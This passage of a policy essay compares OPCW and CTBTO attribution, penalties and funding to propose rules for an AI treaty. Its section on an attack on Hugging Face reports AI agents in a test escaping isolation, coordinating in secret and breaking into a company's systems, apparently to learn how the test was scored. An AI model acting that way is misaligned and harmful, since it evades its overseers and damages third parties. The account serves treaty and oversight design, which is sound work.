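| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 16 people affected | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine, dropped on a hospital | At least 30 affected | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 60 affected | Syrian air force | 3 years |
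| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | 12 affected | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 3 years |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 killed, dozens more affected | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 5 years |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | 11 affected | Islamic State | 8 years |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 injured | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 9 years |

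The list may grow. Fact-finding work inside Syria resumed in November 2025, as the OPCW told its council the following March.

The team calls itself a fact-finder and leaves the council and the Conference to judge whether these findings show that Syria broke the convention. Those two bodies also have a separate power to penalise a member. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the convention is vague about who decides whether a member has broken it. Some of its negotiators thought each government should judge for itself, while others expected the council to do it.

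### Was the 2018 decision legal?

The Russian Foreign Ministry argues in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that no organ of the OPCW has a mandate to assign responsibility for chemical weapons use, and that only an amendment to the convention could create one. The ministry also says that attribution is part of the power to coerce states, which belongs to the Security Council. Russia could block attribution by either route, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it and Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

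Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, makes a fuller legal case against the decision. He argues that the OPCW verifies whether members have told the truth about the weapons they possess, whereas attribution concerns what a state did in a war. He also finds that the convention gives the Secretariat a modest role. The Secretariat must refer its doubts about compliance to the council, but the 2018 decision hands the question back to the Secretariat.

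The convention's text is a good answer to both points. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their possession, and its Verification Annex has a part on investigating alleged use. Paragraph 26 of that part, which the 2018 decision cites, requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Article VIII also lets the Conference and the Council delegate functions to the Secretariat. Orakhelashvili quotes that clause but gives it little weight. He also concedes that finding out who was responsible is not in itself enforcement, which weakens Russia's claim about the Security Council.

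His practical objection is stronger. The resolution that created the joint mechanism obliged Syria to cooperate, and the Conference could not impose that duty. He doubted that the Secretariat could investigate a state it couldn't enter. Syria kept the team out for more than five years. This slowed the work, but the team still reached findings from evidence outside the country.

India had a different worry. Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* quotes its warning that the decision would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers", open to partisan use. This concern deserves an answer even if the decision was legal, because one person appoints the investigators and approves the report, and that person can lose his job as Bustani did.

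No court has ruled on this dispute. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a text that would have curbed the new power to attribute attacks, but it lost by 82 votes to 30, according to The Moscow Times. The legal case for the team seems stronger than the case against it, but Russia still raises the objection. An AI treaty could avoid the argument by including the power to attribute in its original text, because states that might later be suspects have less reason to oppose it at that stage.

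### Douma

In April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in Ghouta, and government forces were bombarding it. On the evening of 7 April dozens of people died in an apartment building. Videos showed bodies on the stairs and floors, many with foam at the mouth, and a yellow cylinder lying over a hole in the roof terrace. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the scene.

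The Fact-Finding Mission reached the buildings two weeks later. In July it reported that it had found no trace of nerve agents. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine.

Two OPCW inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote in an assessment leaked in May 2019 that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the mission, complained that a redraft of its first report had misrepresented the evidence. WikiLeaks began publishing his emails and other internal documents in November 2019.

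The scientific dispute was largely about how the victims died. Chlorine stings the eyes and throat and usually drives people out of a room before it kills them, but many of the dead in Douma seemed to have collapsed together. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, a partisan article supporting the dissenters, says that toxicologists whom OPCW staff consulted in Germany in June 2018 ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. It adds that the final report's timeline omitted this meeting.

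Fernando Arias, who had become Director-General in July 2018, hired outside investigators to look into the leak. They reported in February 2020 that the two inspectors, who had by then left, had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias said that Henderson was never a member of the Fact-Finding Mission, which Henderson disputes, and that Whelan had not gone to Douma. He said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inquiry was about the leak, so it did not settle whether their scientific objections were right.

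Russia took the dispute to the Security Council, where Henderson spoke by video in January 2020. Russia invited Bustani to speak that October, but the council voted not to hear him.

The Investigation and Identification Team then spent two years on the case. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it could name, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports. The team consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. A cylinder that empties into a building through a hole in the roof can produce much higher concentrations than a release outdoors, which may explain why people had no time to leave.

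The evidence supports the team's account much better than the theory that rebels staged the attack. To stage it, the rebels would have had to bring two heavy cylinders into a town under bombardment, damage them convincingly and account for 43 bodies. Medics from Douma had told Russian and Syrian officials that there was no chemical attack, but after Assad fell, some of the medics told the news agency AFP that his security services had forced them to say so.

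The dissenters' complaints about procedure have more merit. The OPCW could have published Henderson's assessment in 2019 with a point-by-point reply. Instead, readers learned of it from a leak and waited almost four years for the most detailed answer. An AI secretariat should publish its staff's serious dissents next to the findings they dispute, anonymously if the authors prefer. Some of its engineers would come from rival countries, so it would probably have more dissent than the OPCW.

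### Naming the chemical but not the culprit

Outside Syria, the OPCW mostly uses technical assistance visits. Under Article VIII, any member can ask the Secretariat for technical help. The Secretariat's experts then collect or receive samples, send them to approved laboratories and report what the chemical was, but not who used it.

SIPRI (2020) describes the two best-known OPCW visits. After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, laboratories found that the nerve agent had almost no impurities. British prosecutors charged two Russians that September, based on evidence other than the laboratory results. In 2020 Germany asked for a visit after Alexei Navalny was poisoned. After the OPCW confirmed that a nerve agent had been used, France and Germany said they saw no plausible explanation except Russian responsibility.

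In both cases, the OPCW confirmed the chemical findings and the accusing governments named Russia. A chemical result is hard to dismiss, and the Secretariat makes fewer enemies by not assigning blame. But this leaves the most contested step, naming who did it, to a government with an interest in the answer.

The visits to Ukraine show the limits more clearly. Tear gas is legal for policing but not in war. In May 2024 the OPCW said that the accusations Russia and Ukraine had made against each other were "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. Six months later it confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench near the village of Illinka contained CS, a common tear gas. Two reports in 2025 covered four more incidents near Illinka and Mariivka, and laboratories again found riot control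 agents.

Ukraine collected the samples itself, so the results depend partly on its record of who handled them and when. OPCW (2024) records that Arias had to defend the team's methods to members who questioned them. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the Secretariat also told its council that its mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from".

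### Ukraine's report and the British request

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine sent all OPCW members the results of its own investigation into the grenade that fell on border guards' positions at Illinka on 20 September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a Russian drone dropping the grenade. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, they also traced such grenades to a company in Russia's state defence industry, which mass-produces them, and a military arsenal, which passes them on to units at the front. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

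Ukraine says it has recorded 14,189 such attacks and that 3,664 soldiers have sought medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). Its report examines one attack, so it can't verify the total. It is good evidence that Russian troops used CS that day, and the way the grenades reached the front suggests they did so more than once.

The OPCW helped Ukraine's investigators and confirmed that their methods met its standards, but it did not adopt their conclusion. A week later Britain told the Conference, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, that the "necessary next step" was for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union made a similar request, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens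 of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

It isn't clear that the OPCW would need a new vote to make its own finding about who carried out a chemical attack outside Syria. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* reports Russian ambassador Vladimir Tarabrin's claim that the 2018 decision concerned only Syria. He is wrong about paragraph 20, which lets the Director-General lend experts to any member investigating an attack on its territory. But that paragraph doesn't plainly authorize an independent finding like those on Syria, so a cautious Director-General would want the Conference's approval.

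The Conference could probably give it. A decision needs twice as many yes votes as no votes. If the 46 members that voted for Russia in that month's council election all voted no, supporters would need 92 votes, fewer than Poland or Estonia won. Some of the members that voted for those two countries would abstain on a direct accusation against Russia, so the result could be close.

The British statement also shows why national investigations can't replace an independent one. Britain asked Sudan to investigate reports of chemical weapons use there and share its findings, though the United States had accused Sudan's own army of using the weapons. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt Sudan's findings about itself, or Ukraine's about its enemy, unless somebody independent had checked them.

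### Why the CTBTO can leave judgement to states

The CTBTO has no equivalent of the Investigation and Identification Team, because it leaves the judgement on each event to governments.

Establishing what happened without naming who did it works better for nuclear tests than it would for gas attacks, because the location of an underground explosion usually identifies the culprit. If a device explodes under a mountain in North Korea, it is clear which government put it there. It is harder to tell whether the explosion was nuclear, as in the dispute over the tremors near China's test site. With chlorine, it is often easier to establish that the gas was used than who used it.

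The location of a nuclear test usually shows who carried it out, but a test at sea is an exception. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, typical of a nuclear explosion, and no government has ever admitted to a test. Under Article IV of the test-ban treaty, inspectors would also gather facts that might help identify the violator, but governments would still draw the conclusion.

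An AI attack is more like a gas attack. The victim usually knows that something has broken into its computers, but the intruder may have come through hijacked machines in several countries.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability.

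OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two research groups it had invited to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

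The reports came 44 days after the attack ended, while the OPCW took more than nine years to name the unit responsible for the Kafr Zeita attack. But the company responsible had come forward and had records of what its agents wrote, and the OPCW had neither advantage. An AI secretariat could not count on them either, particularly if the agents belonged to an army.

The investigation also shared a weakness with Ukraine's, in that an interested party ran each one and chose which outsiders to bring in. An invited investigator usually sees only what the host agrees to show, and may hope for another invitation. METR and Redwood may have seen everything they needed, but a rival government would have to take their word and OpenAI's for it.

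A treaty investigation would have to answer several questions, and different people would hold the evidence for each.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system do it? | Server logs, speed and pattern of the break-in | The victim |
| Which model was it? | Habits in its code, stored copies of its output | The developer |
| Where did it run? | Job records and network traffic | The data centre or cloud company |
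| Who started it? | Accounts, payments, instructions to the model | The operator |
| Did anyone intend the harm? | Instructions, staff messages, the agents' written reasoning | The operator |
| Did a government break the treaty? | Its laws, inspections and response to warnings | The government |

Identifying the AI model used in an attack may not reveal who ran it. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so in Kafr Zeita the helicopter was better evidence of who was responsible than the gas was. Similarly, anyone can run a model whose weights are public. Investigators would therefore need records from the chips that ran the attack, and they would need to collect records from many data centres because they wouldn't know at first which one to search.

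Clues in the code would be weaker evidence than they seem, because attackers can plant them. Suppose four developers are equally likely to be responsible, and investigators find a habit that appears in 90 percent of the code by developer A's model and 10 percent of the code by the others. The chance that A's model wrote the code rises from 25 to 75 percent, and a second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 96 percent. But if attackers using the other developers' models could imitate A's well enough to leave each clue half the time, the two clues together would raise the chance to only 52 percent. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted signs in their software that pointed to North Korea, and Western governments later blamed Russia.

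The secretariat would need the right to demand records as well as receive them. The ban on deleting files after notice of an inspection could also apply once the secretariat announced an investigation, and every operator of a large cluster could have 72 hours to hand over its logs for the relevant period. The treaty should also set out the consequences of missing logs. The Assad government lost little in the team's investigations by staying silent. An AI treaty could let investigators count a failure to hand over logs as evidence against the operator, but not as sufficient evidence by itself, because logs can also be lost when computers fail.

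The investigators' mandate should let a victim's government start an investigation without a vote, and let the secretariat start one itself if victims in several countries report similar attacks. The council would then judge compliance, but it should not be able to block publication of the findings. Otherwise a suspect on a two-member council could suppress them, much as Russia ended the joint mechanism. The mandate should also distinguish a company's actions from its government's compliance. The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would not show that the United States had violated an AI treaty. Investigators would have to determine whether the US government had required the treaty's safeguards and checked that they worked.

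These findings differ too much to share one standard of proof. "Reasonable grounds" seems enough to publish a finding that a company's agents carried out an attack, especially if the company can reply. A finding that a government ordered an attack could lead to sanctions or retaliation, so investigators should have to show that they tested and rejected the main alternatives, including an accident and a planted false trail. The joint mechanism graded its evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming, and an AI secretariat could do the same for each question in the table. For example, it might have overwhelming evidence of which model caused the damage but too little evidence that anyone intended it.

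## Responding when a member breaks the treaty

Once investigators have shown that a government broke the treaty, the other members have to decide how to respond. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves penalties to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties.

The process usually starts in the Executive Council, which can ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, the Conference may suspend some of the state's rights on the council's recommendation. If banned activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures to all members, such as an export ban. Trapp points out that these can't include force, because only the UN Security Council can authorise that. In cases of "particular gravity", the Conference must inform the Security Council and the General Assembly.

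The OPCW cannot expel a member. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party "shall not be deprived of its membership", so *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) is mistaken in saying that the OPCW can "remove a member nation". An AI treaty should keep this rule, because an expelled state would no longer have to declare anything or admit inspectors. A state can withdraw from the convention, but it must give 90 days' notice and explain which extraordinary events led it to leave.

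Article V of the CTBT has almost the same steps. The main differences are that a suspension would last until the Conference lifted it, and that the Conference could choose whether to involve the United Nations. Nobody can use these powers until the treaty is in force. The Security Council has instead sanctioned North Korea for its tests. The treaty's own penalties would not have applied even if it had been in force, because North Korea has not signed it.

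Syria is the only country against which OPCW members have used the whole of Article XII.

| Step | Who decides | What happened to Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Request with a deadline | Council | July 2020: three demands, to be met in 90 days |
| Loss of rights | Conference | April 2021: no votes, no candidacies, no offices |
| Collective measures | Conference | November 2023: members advised to block exports of certain chemicals and equipment |
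| Involving the UN | Conference, or the council if the case is urgent | Monthly reports to the Security Council since 2013 |

### A false declaration

When Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, it declared 27 production facilities and, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014, during its civil war, Syria shipped the chemicals out of the country for other members to destroy. The OPCW verified the destruction of every declared facility.

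Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. In 2014 the secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to go through the gaps with Syrian officials, and the team has since raised 26 issues. One concerned a plant that Syria said it had never used, although the team's evidence indicated that nerve agents had been made or loaded into weapons there. By May 2026 the secretariat had settled only seven of the 26 issues. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

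The team depended on the government it was checking, because Syria chose which papers to hand over and which experts the team could interview. The team could take samples, compare documents and point out contradictions, but when it disproved one explanation, Syrian officials could offer another.

In July 2020, three months after OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah, the council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the attacks, declare any remaining weapons and settle all open issues. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria met none of these demands by the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received this penalty before, according to an AP report in Newsday.

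According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria lost its votes in the Conference and the council, the right to stand for the council, and the right to hold office in either body. It could still attend meetings and circulate documents, and all its obligations remained.

The suspension had little visible effect. Syria lost one vote out of 193 in an organization where it was already outvoted. It then refused a visa to one of the Declaration Assessment Team's experts, which held up the next round of talks. The 2023 export measures probably added little too, since many of the countries that made the relevant equipment already restricted trade with Syria.

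The Security Council had more power than the OPCW. In resolution 2118, adopted in September 2013, it decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. But each measure still needed a new vote, and when Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

### What changed after Assad

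Assad fled in December 2024. The OPCW held that Syria's obligations continue under any government, so inspectors could return without a new agreement on whether the convention applied. In February 2025 the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the one to identify who used chemical weapons. Teams began visiting sites the next month.

Besides the 26 locations that Assad's government had declared, the OPCW secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. At that pace, visiting 100 would take almost six years. The new government had also handed over documents, and in April the OPCW counted more than 50,000 pages.

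The finds confirmed that the secretariat had been right to doubt the old declaration. Samples from rotting buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 a team in the coastal and central regions found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Syria itself reported more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24. In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding another production facility, a nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas*.

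In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. They had not verified the destruction of any chemical munitions in Syria since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The bombs were empty, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no poison. In early November a team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported.

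Access hasn't solved every problem. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The secretariat withdrew its staff for several weeks in spring 2026 because of threats in the region, and Syria's UN ambassador says that Israeli strikes have at times completely stopped destruction work. Foreign Minister Asaad al-Shaibani also blames mines and the old government's destruction of records for the difficulties, according to Haberler's *Suriye Dışişleri Bakanı Şeybani* (2026). He said in October that 18 people suspected of chemical weapons crimes were in custody.

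While Assad's government was deceiving it, the OPCW secretariat saw the declared stockpile destroyed and kept a record of the open questions, available to any government. Its teams therefore had a list of contradictions to work through when they returned. But the secretariat hadn't found the bombs or stopped the attacks, and its teams gained access to the sites because of a rebel offensive, not a decision in The Hague.

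The early success also depended on an unusual agreement between the United States and Russia. In 2013 Russia wanted Syria, its ally, to give up the declared stockpile to prevent American air strikes. Once the two countries were on opposite sides, the secretariat had the same legal powers but much less influence over Syria.

### Getting its rights back

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed everything the council had asked for in 2020. In November 2025, before Syria had met this condition, the members adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the council restore the rights on the basis of "any progress made". They added that this set no precedent. Syria still hadn't met the original condition in 2026, with 19 issues unresolved.

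The OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar that 66 other members co-sponsored. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". On the same day, the council approved a destruction plan and inspection arrangements for two storage sites.

By restoring Syria's rights, the members gave up some leverage while most of the questions were still open, and a future violator will probably cite the case regardless of the decision's wording on precedent. But the decision was reasonable. Under Article XII, a suspension lasts until the state "undertakes the necessary action", which doesn't clearly mean until it has finished. Syria was cooperating, and most of the remaining work was searching rather than persuading the government to cooperate.

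Russia still disputes much of the OPCW's case against Syria's former government. In January 2026 its delegate accused the organization of fabricating evidence, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In September, days after Syria had begun destroying the newly found weapons, Russia's UN ambassador still referred to "so-called concealed elements" of the programme (The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026)).

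### A member with a veto

In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told the council that Russia had repeatedly used Novichok agents, was systematically using riot control agents in Ukraine, and had "highly likely" poisoned Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The OPCW hasn't used any part of Article XII against it.

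Russia's veto in the UN Security Council only partly explains why the UN and the OPCW haven't penalized it over alleged chemical weapons use, because the veto doesn't apply at the OPCW. The OPCW's Executive Council could ask Russia to change its conduct if 28 members voted to do so, and Russia no longer has a seat there. If Russia didn't comply, the Conference of the States Parties could suspend its treaty rights by a two-thirds majority. But the case against Syria started from an official finding that Syria had used chemical weapons, and no OPCW body has made such a finding against Russia.

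A vote to suspend Russia might also fail. Syria's suspension got 87 votes, and Russia's could need 92 if every country that backed Russia in November's council election voted no. Suspension wouldn't hurt Russia much either, since it would lose only its vote in the Conference, and it could respond by leaving the convention and ending inspections of its large chemical industry.

Governments have therefore acted individually to punish Russia. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than twenty countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats. The European Union and Britain later sanctioned officials, a research institute and members of the army's chemical troops. The United States imposed sanctions over Salisbury in 2018 and over Ukraine in 2024.

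These measures had an advantage over Article XII because nobody could veto them, but there is little sign that they deterred violations. Navalny's first poisoning came two years after the Salisbury sanctions, and the use of tear gas in Ukraine continued after 2024. By then Russia was under such heavy sanctions for the invasion that a few more for chemical weapons hardly changed its position.

The American sanctions over Salisbury came from a 1991 law that was meant to work almost automatically. Once the president determines that a government has used chemical weapons, he must impose one set of sanctions, and a harsher set three months later unless that government gives assurances and allows inspections. The law required the second set in November 2018, but President Trump didn't impose it until August 2019.

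### Penalties for an AI treaty

Wasil and colleagues ask how to divide the response to a violation among an AI organization, the Security Council and individual members, but they don't answer the question. Each choice would be effective against different countries.

Penalties within the organization are the easiest to agree on and the weakest, at least if a state can lose only its votes. An AI treaty could offer more valuable benefits, such as access to shared computing power, and withdraw them from violators. Like the OPCW, it should hold violators to their duties, so that inspectors keep their right to enter. But if the council consisted only of the United States and China, the accused country could block its own suspension if it had a vote, and its rival would decide alone if it did not.

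Referral to the Security Council would be useless against a permanent member, which could veto any action. It could work against a country that no permanent member would protect. UN sanctions on Iran helped to produce the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme, although the United States abandoned that agreement three years later. Sanctions can fail even when the permanent members agree, as North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons through eleven years of them.

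The more promising option is for members to commit in advance to stop selling chips to a violator. A cut-off would hurt most countries because so few companies make advanced chips. Wasil mentions an earlier proposal, "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits and enforce export controls.

A chip embargo would work slowly. Suppose a violator has 100,000 chips, gets no new ones and loses 10 percent a year to breakdowns. After three years it still has about 73,000. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, those chips can do what would have taken about two million at the start. A rival that began with the same number and doubled its chips every year would have eleven times as many. The violator would be far behind, but it could still train more dangerous models than when the embargo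 began. Ending its access to foreign cloud services would have an effect within hours, but only on runs that used them.

A chip embargo would also be least useful against the two most important members, the United States and China. American companies design most of the chips, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the country it relies on for protection. China makes some chips of its own, and American export controls already keep it from buying others. A treaty that allowed more sales to China would give the threat of an embargo more force, because there would be more sales to cut off.

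Syria's experience suggests that such a promise should take effect without another vote. Under the 2015 Iran agreement, if a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would therefore restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the rule could not make them enforce the sanctions.

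An AI treaty could use the same idea for chips. After an official finding of a violation, exporters would have to stop deliveries within 30 days unless two-thirds of the council voted against the ban. Each exporting country should pass the necessary law before it joins. Only a finding that meets the stricter standard of proof should trigger the ban, because a mistaken finding does much more damage when the penalty is automatic.

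If the United States or China broke the treaty, the main penalty would be the other's response. When Russia halted inspections under New START, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in 2023, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Such restraint would be even more important in AI, because answering a forbidden training run with another would create a second dangerous model. The treaty could list the responses it allows, such as withholding data, chips and cloud services, and rule out copying the violation. This would not force either country to comply, but it would give the injured country a way to respond without abandoning the treaty.

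The treaty should also set out stages by which a violator can recover what it lost. The violator could regain access to meetings and shared data when it opened its sites and records, its vote when it corrected its declaration, and its chip supply only when inspectors had checked every suspected site. If the OPCW's members had set such stages in 2021, they could have rewarded Syria's new government without setting aside their own condition.

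## Money and staff

The OPCW's teams finally had access to Syria's sites in 2026, but by November the organization was running out of money to send them. Most of the shortfall came from one member, the United States.

### Who pays

Members' dues pay for most of the work at both organizations. Each country's share follows the UN scale, which is based mainly on national income and capped at 22 percent. Both organizations adjust the scale because their membership differs from the UN's.

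| | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €82.9 million in 2026 | Roughly $130 million |
| Staff | Roughly 500, of whom about 100 are inspectors | Roughly 300 |
| A debtor loses its vote | When it owes two full years' dues | After one year without paying in full |
| Other support | Gifts, and charges for watching weapons destruction | Gifts, and work by states that host stations |

The CTBTO has a larger budget than the OPCW because it runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. According to Mayhew and Höfter, its budget has traditionally risen only with inflation, and the 2026–27 budget doesn't keep up with inflation. Signatories paid more than 90 percent of their dues in both 2022 and 2023, though some have been in arrears for many years. The Preparatory Commission can let a state in arrears keep its vote if the state failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

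Dues were supposed to provide €80.0 million of the OPCW's 2026 budget. The OPCW planned to spend €33.2 million on verification and €47.5 million on international cooperation, administration and other costs, and to put the rest of the budget into special funds.

The convention also makes states that own chemical weapons pay for the inspectors who watch the destruction, but those states have been slow to pay. *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that these states owed the OPCW more than $2 million, which the organization had counted on in its budgets. By the end of 2019 the debt was €8.0 million, and the states paid off only €0.6 million of it in the next nine months, according to OPCW (2020). An AI agency that billed governments for inspecting their data centres could expect similar trouble, especially from a government that disliked the results.

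Voluntary contributions pay for most of the OPCW's Syria mission. Britain has given the mission's trust fund £3.85 million since Assad fell, more than any other member, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Donors choose what their money is for, which helps a mission that many governments care about, but few are likely to fund routine inspections of, say, solvent factories.

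Some members also try to choose what their dues pay for. Gazeta.Ru's *Россия отказалась финансировать созданный США комитет в ОЗХО* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said Russia would keep withholding the part of its dues meant for the Investigation and Identification Team. Withholding alone can't stop the team, because the OPCW can pay for it from other members' dues, but it leaves less money for everything else.

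### The crisis of November 2026

In October OPCW Director-General Dallafior Matter warned that members had paid less than 65 percent of the year's dues, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). Her staff were writing emergency financial plans instead of doing their normal work. On 20 November she told staff by email that the organization's "largest payer" had still not paid its 2026 dues in full, according to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

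On the following Monday the head of the OPCW told the Conference about the December pause and the €20 million gap, which was equal to a quarter of the budget. She said that if the arrears did not arrive very soon, planned operations would have to stop from 1 January so that the OPCW could meet its financial obligations (Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026)).

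The United States owed about $17 million for 2026, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). At the exchange rate Deutsch uses, that is about €15.5 million, or more than three-quarters of the gap. Sada El-Balad adds that the OPCW had used up its reserve, and that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 that month, but the gifts were earmarked and couldn't fill the gap. The shortage threatened travel, security and equipment for the work in Syria and Ukraine, and would have kept the OPCW from taking on a new emergency such as Sudan. The savings have to come from the missions because a secretariat can't cut its payroll in a few weeks.

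At the same Conference, the members considered a revised budget for 2027 that included a return to 241 industrial inspections. The Executive Council had backed it unanimously. The members had also approved the 2026 budget, but approval only authorises spending and does not ensure that the money is available.

The OPCW's safeguards were too weak for a debt of this size. Its reserve is meant to hold €8 million to €9 million, which is about half of the American share and enough for roughly five weeks of spending. The loss of voting rights comes too late to matter. If the United States had paid its earlier dues, it could not lose its vote before 2028, and it would then lose one vote out of 193.

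The number of members in arrears is a poor guide to the financial danger to the OPCW. In 2002 the auditors counted 30 members with unpaid dues totaling nearly $1 million. In September 2020, 23 members had lost their votes because of arrears, and in November 2025, 32 members were in arrears. The organization could keep working throughout because most of them owed little.

OPCW (2023) had warned that the organization might have to draw on its reserve that December if dues came late. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* noted in 2021 that the United States had sometimes fallen behind on its dues.

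If a member pays its dues in December, the OPCW may already have cancelled inspections planned for June, and it ends the year with a surplus it could not use. In 2025 the members had to make a special decision to let the OPCW keep €3.4 million left over from 2023. They put about half of it into security, including repairs to weaknesses exposed when demonstrators forced their way into the headquarters in 2021.

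Other organizations also face late or unpaid dues. The United States and China provide 45 percent of the IAEA's budget and increasingly pay late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint about the two countries' UN dues in July 2026 (JURIST, *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights*, 2026). *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes hiring freezes at the World Trade Organization. American arrears at the OPCW therefore look more like part of a general retreat from international organizations than a protest against its inspectors, though the inspectors have to stay at home either way.

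### Seven years and out

OPCW employees can normally serve for only seven years. The members adopted this limit in the late 1990s because they didn't want a permanent bureaucracy. Turnover brings in people with recent experience and opens posts to more nationalities. It also makes it harder for officials to become too powerful or too close to the companies they inspect.

The OPCW's seven-year limit on service causes a steady loss of experience. If all of 100 inspectors stayed exactly seven years, about 14 would leave every year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' service. Somebody hired when Syria joined in 2013 would normally have left by 2020, five years before the OPCW's teams could return. The CTBTO has a similar limit. An employee who arrived just after its 2014 exercise in Jordan would normally have left well before the next one, in Namibia in 2026.

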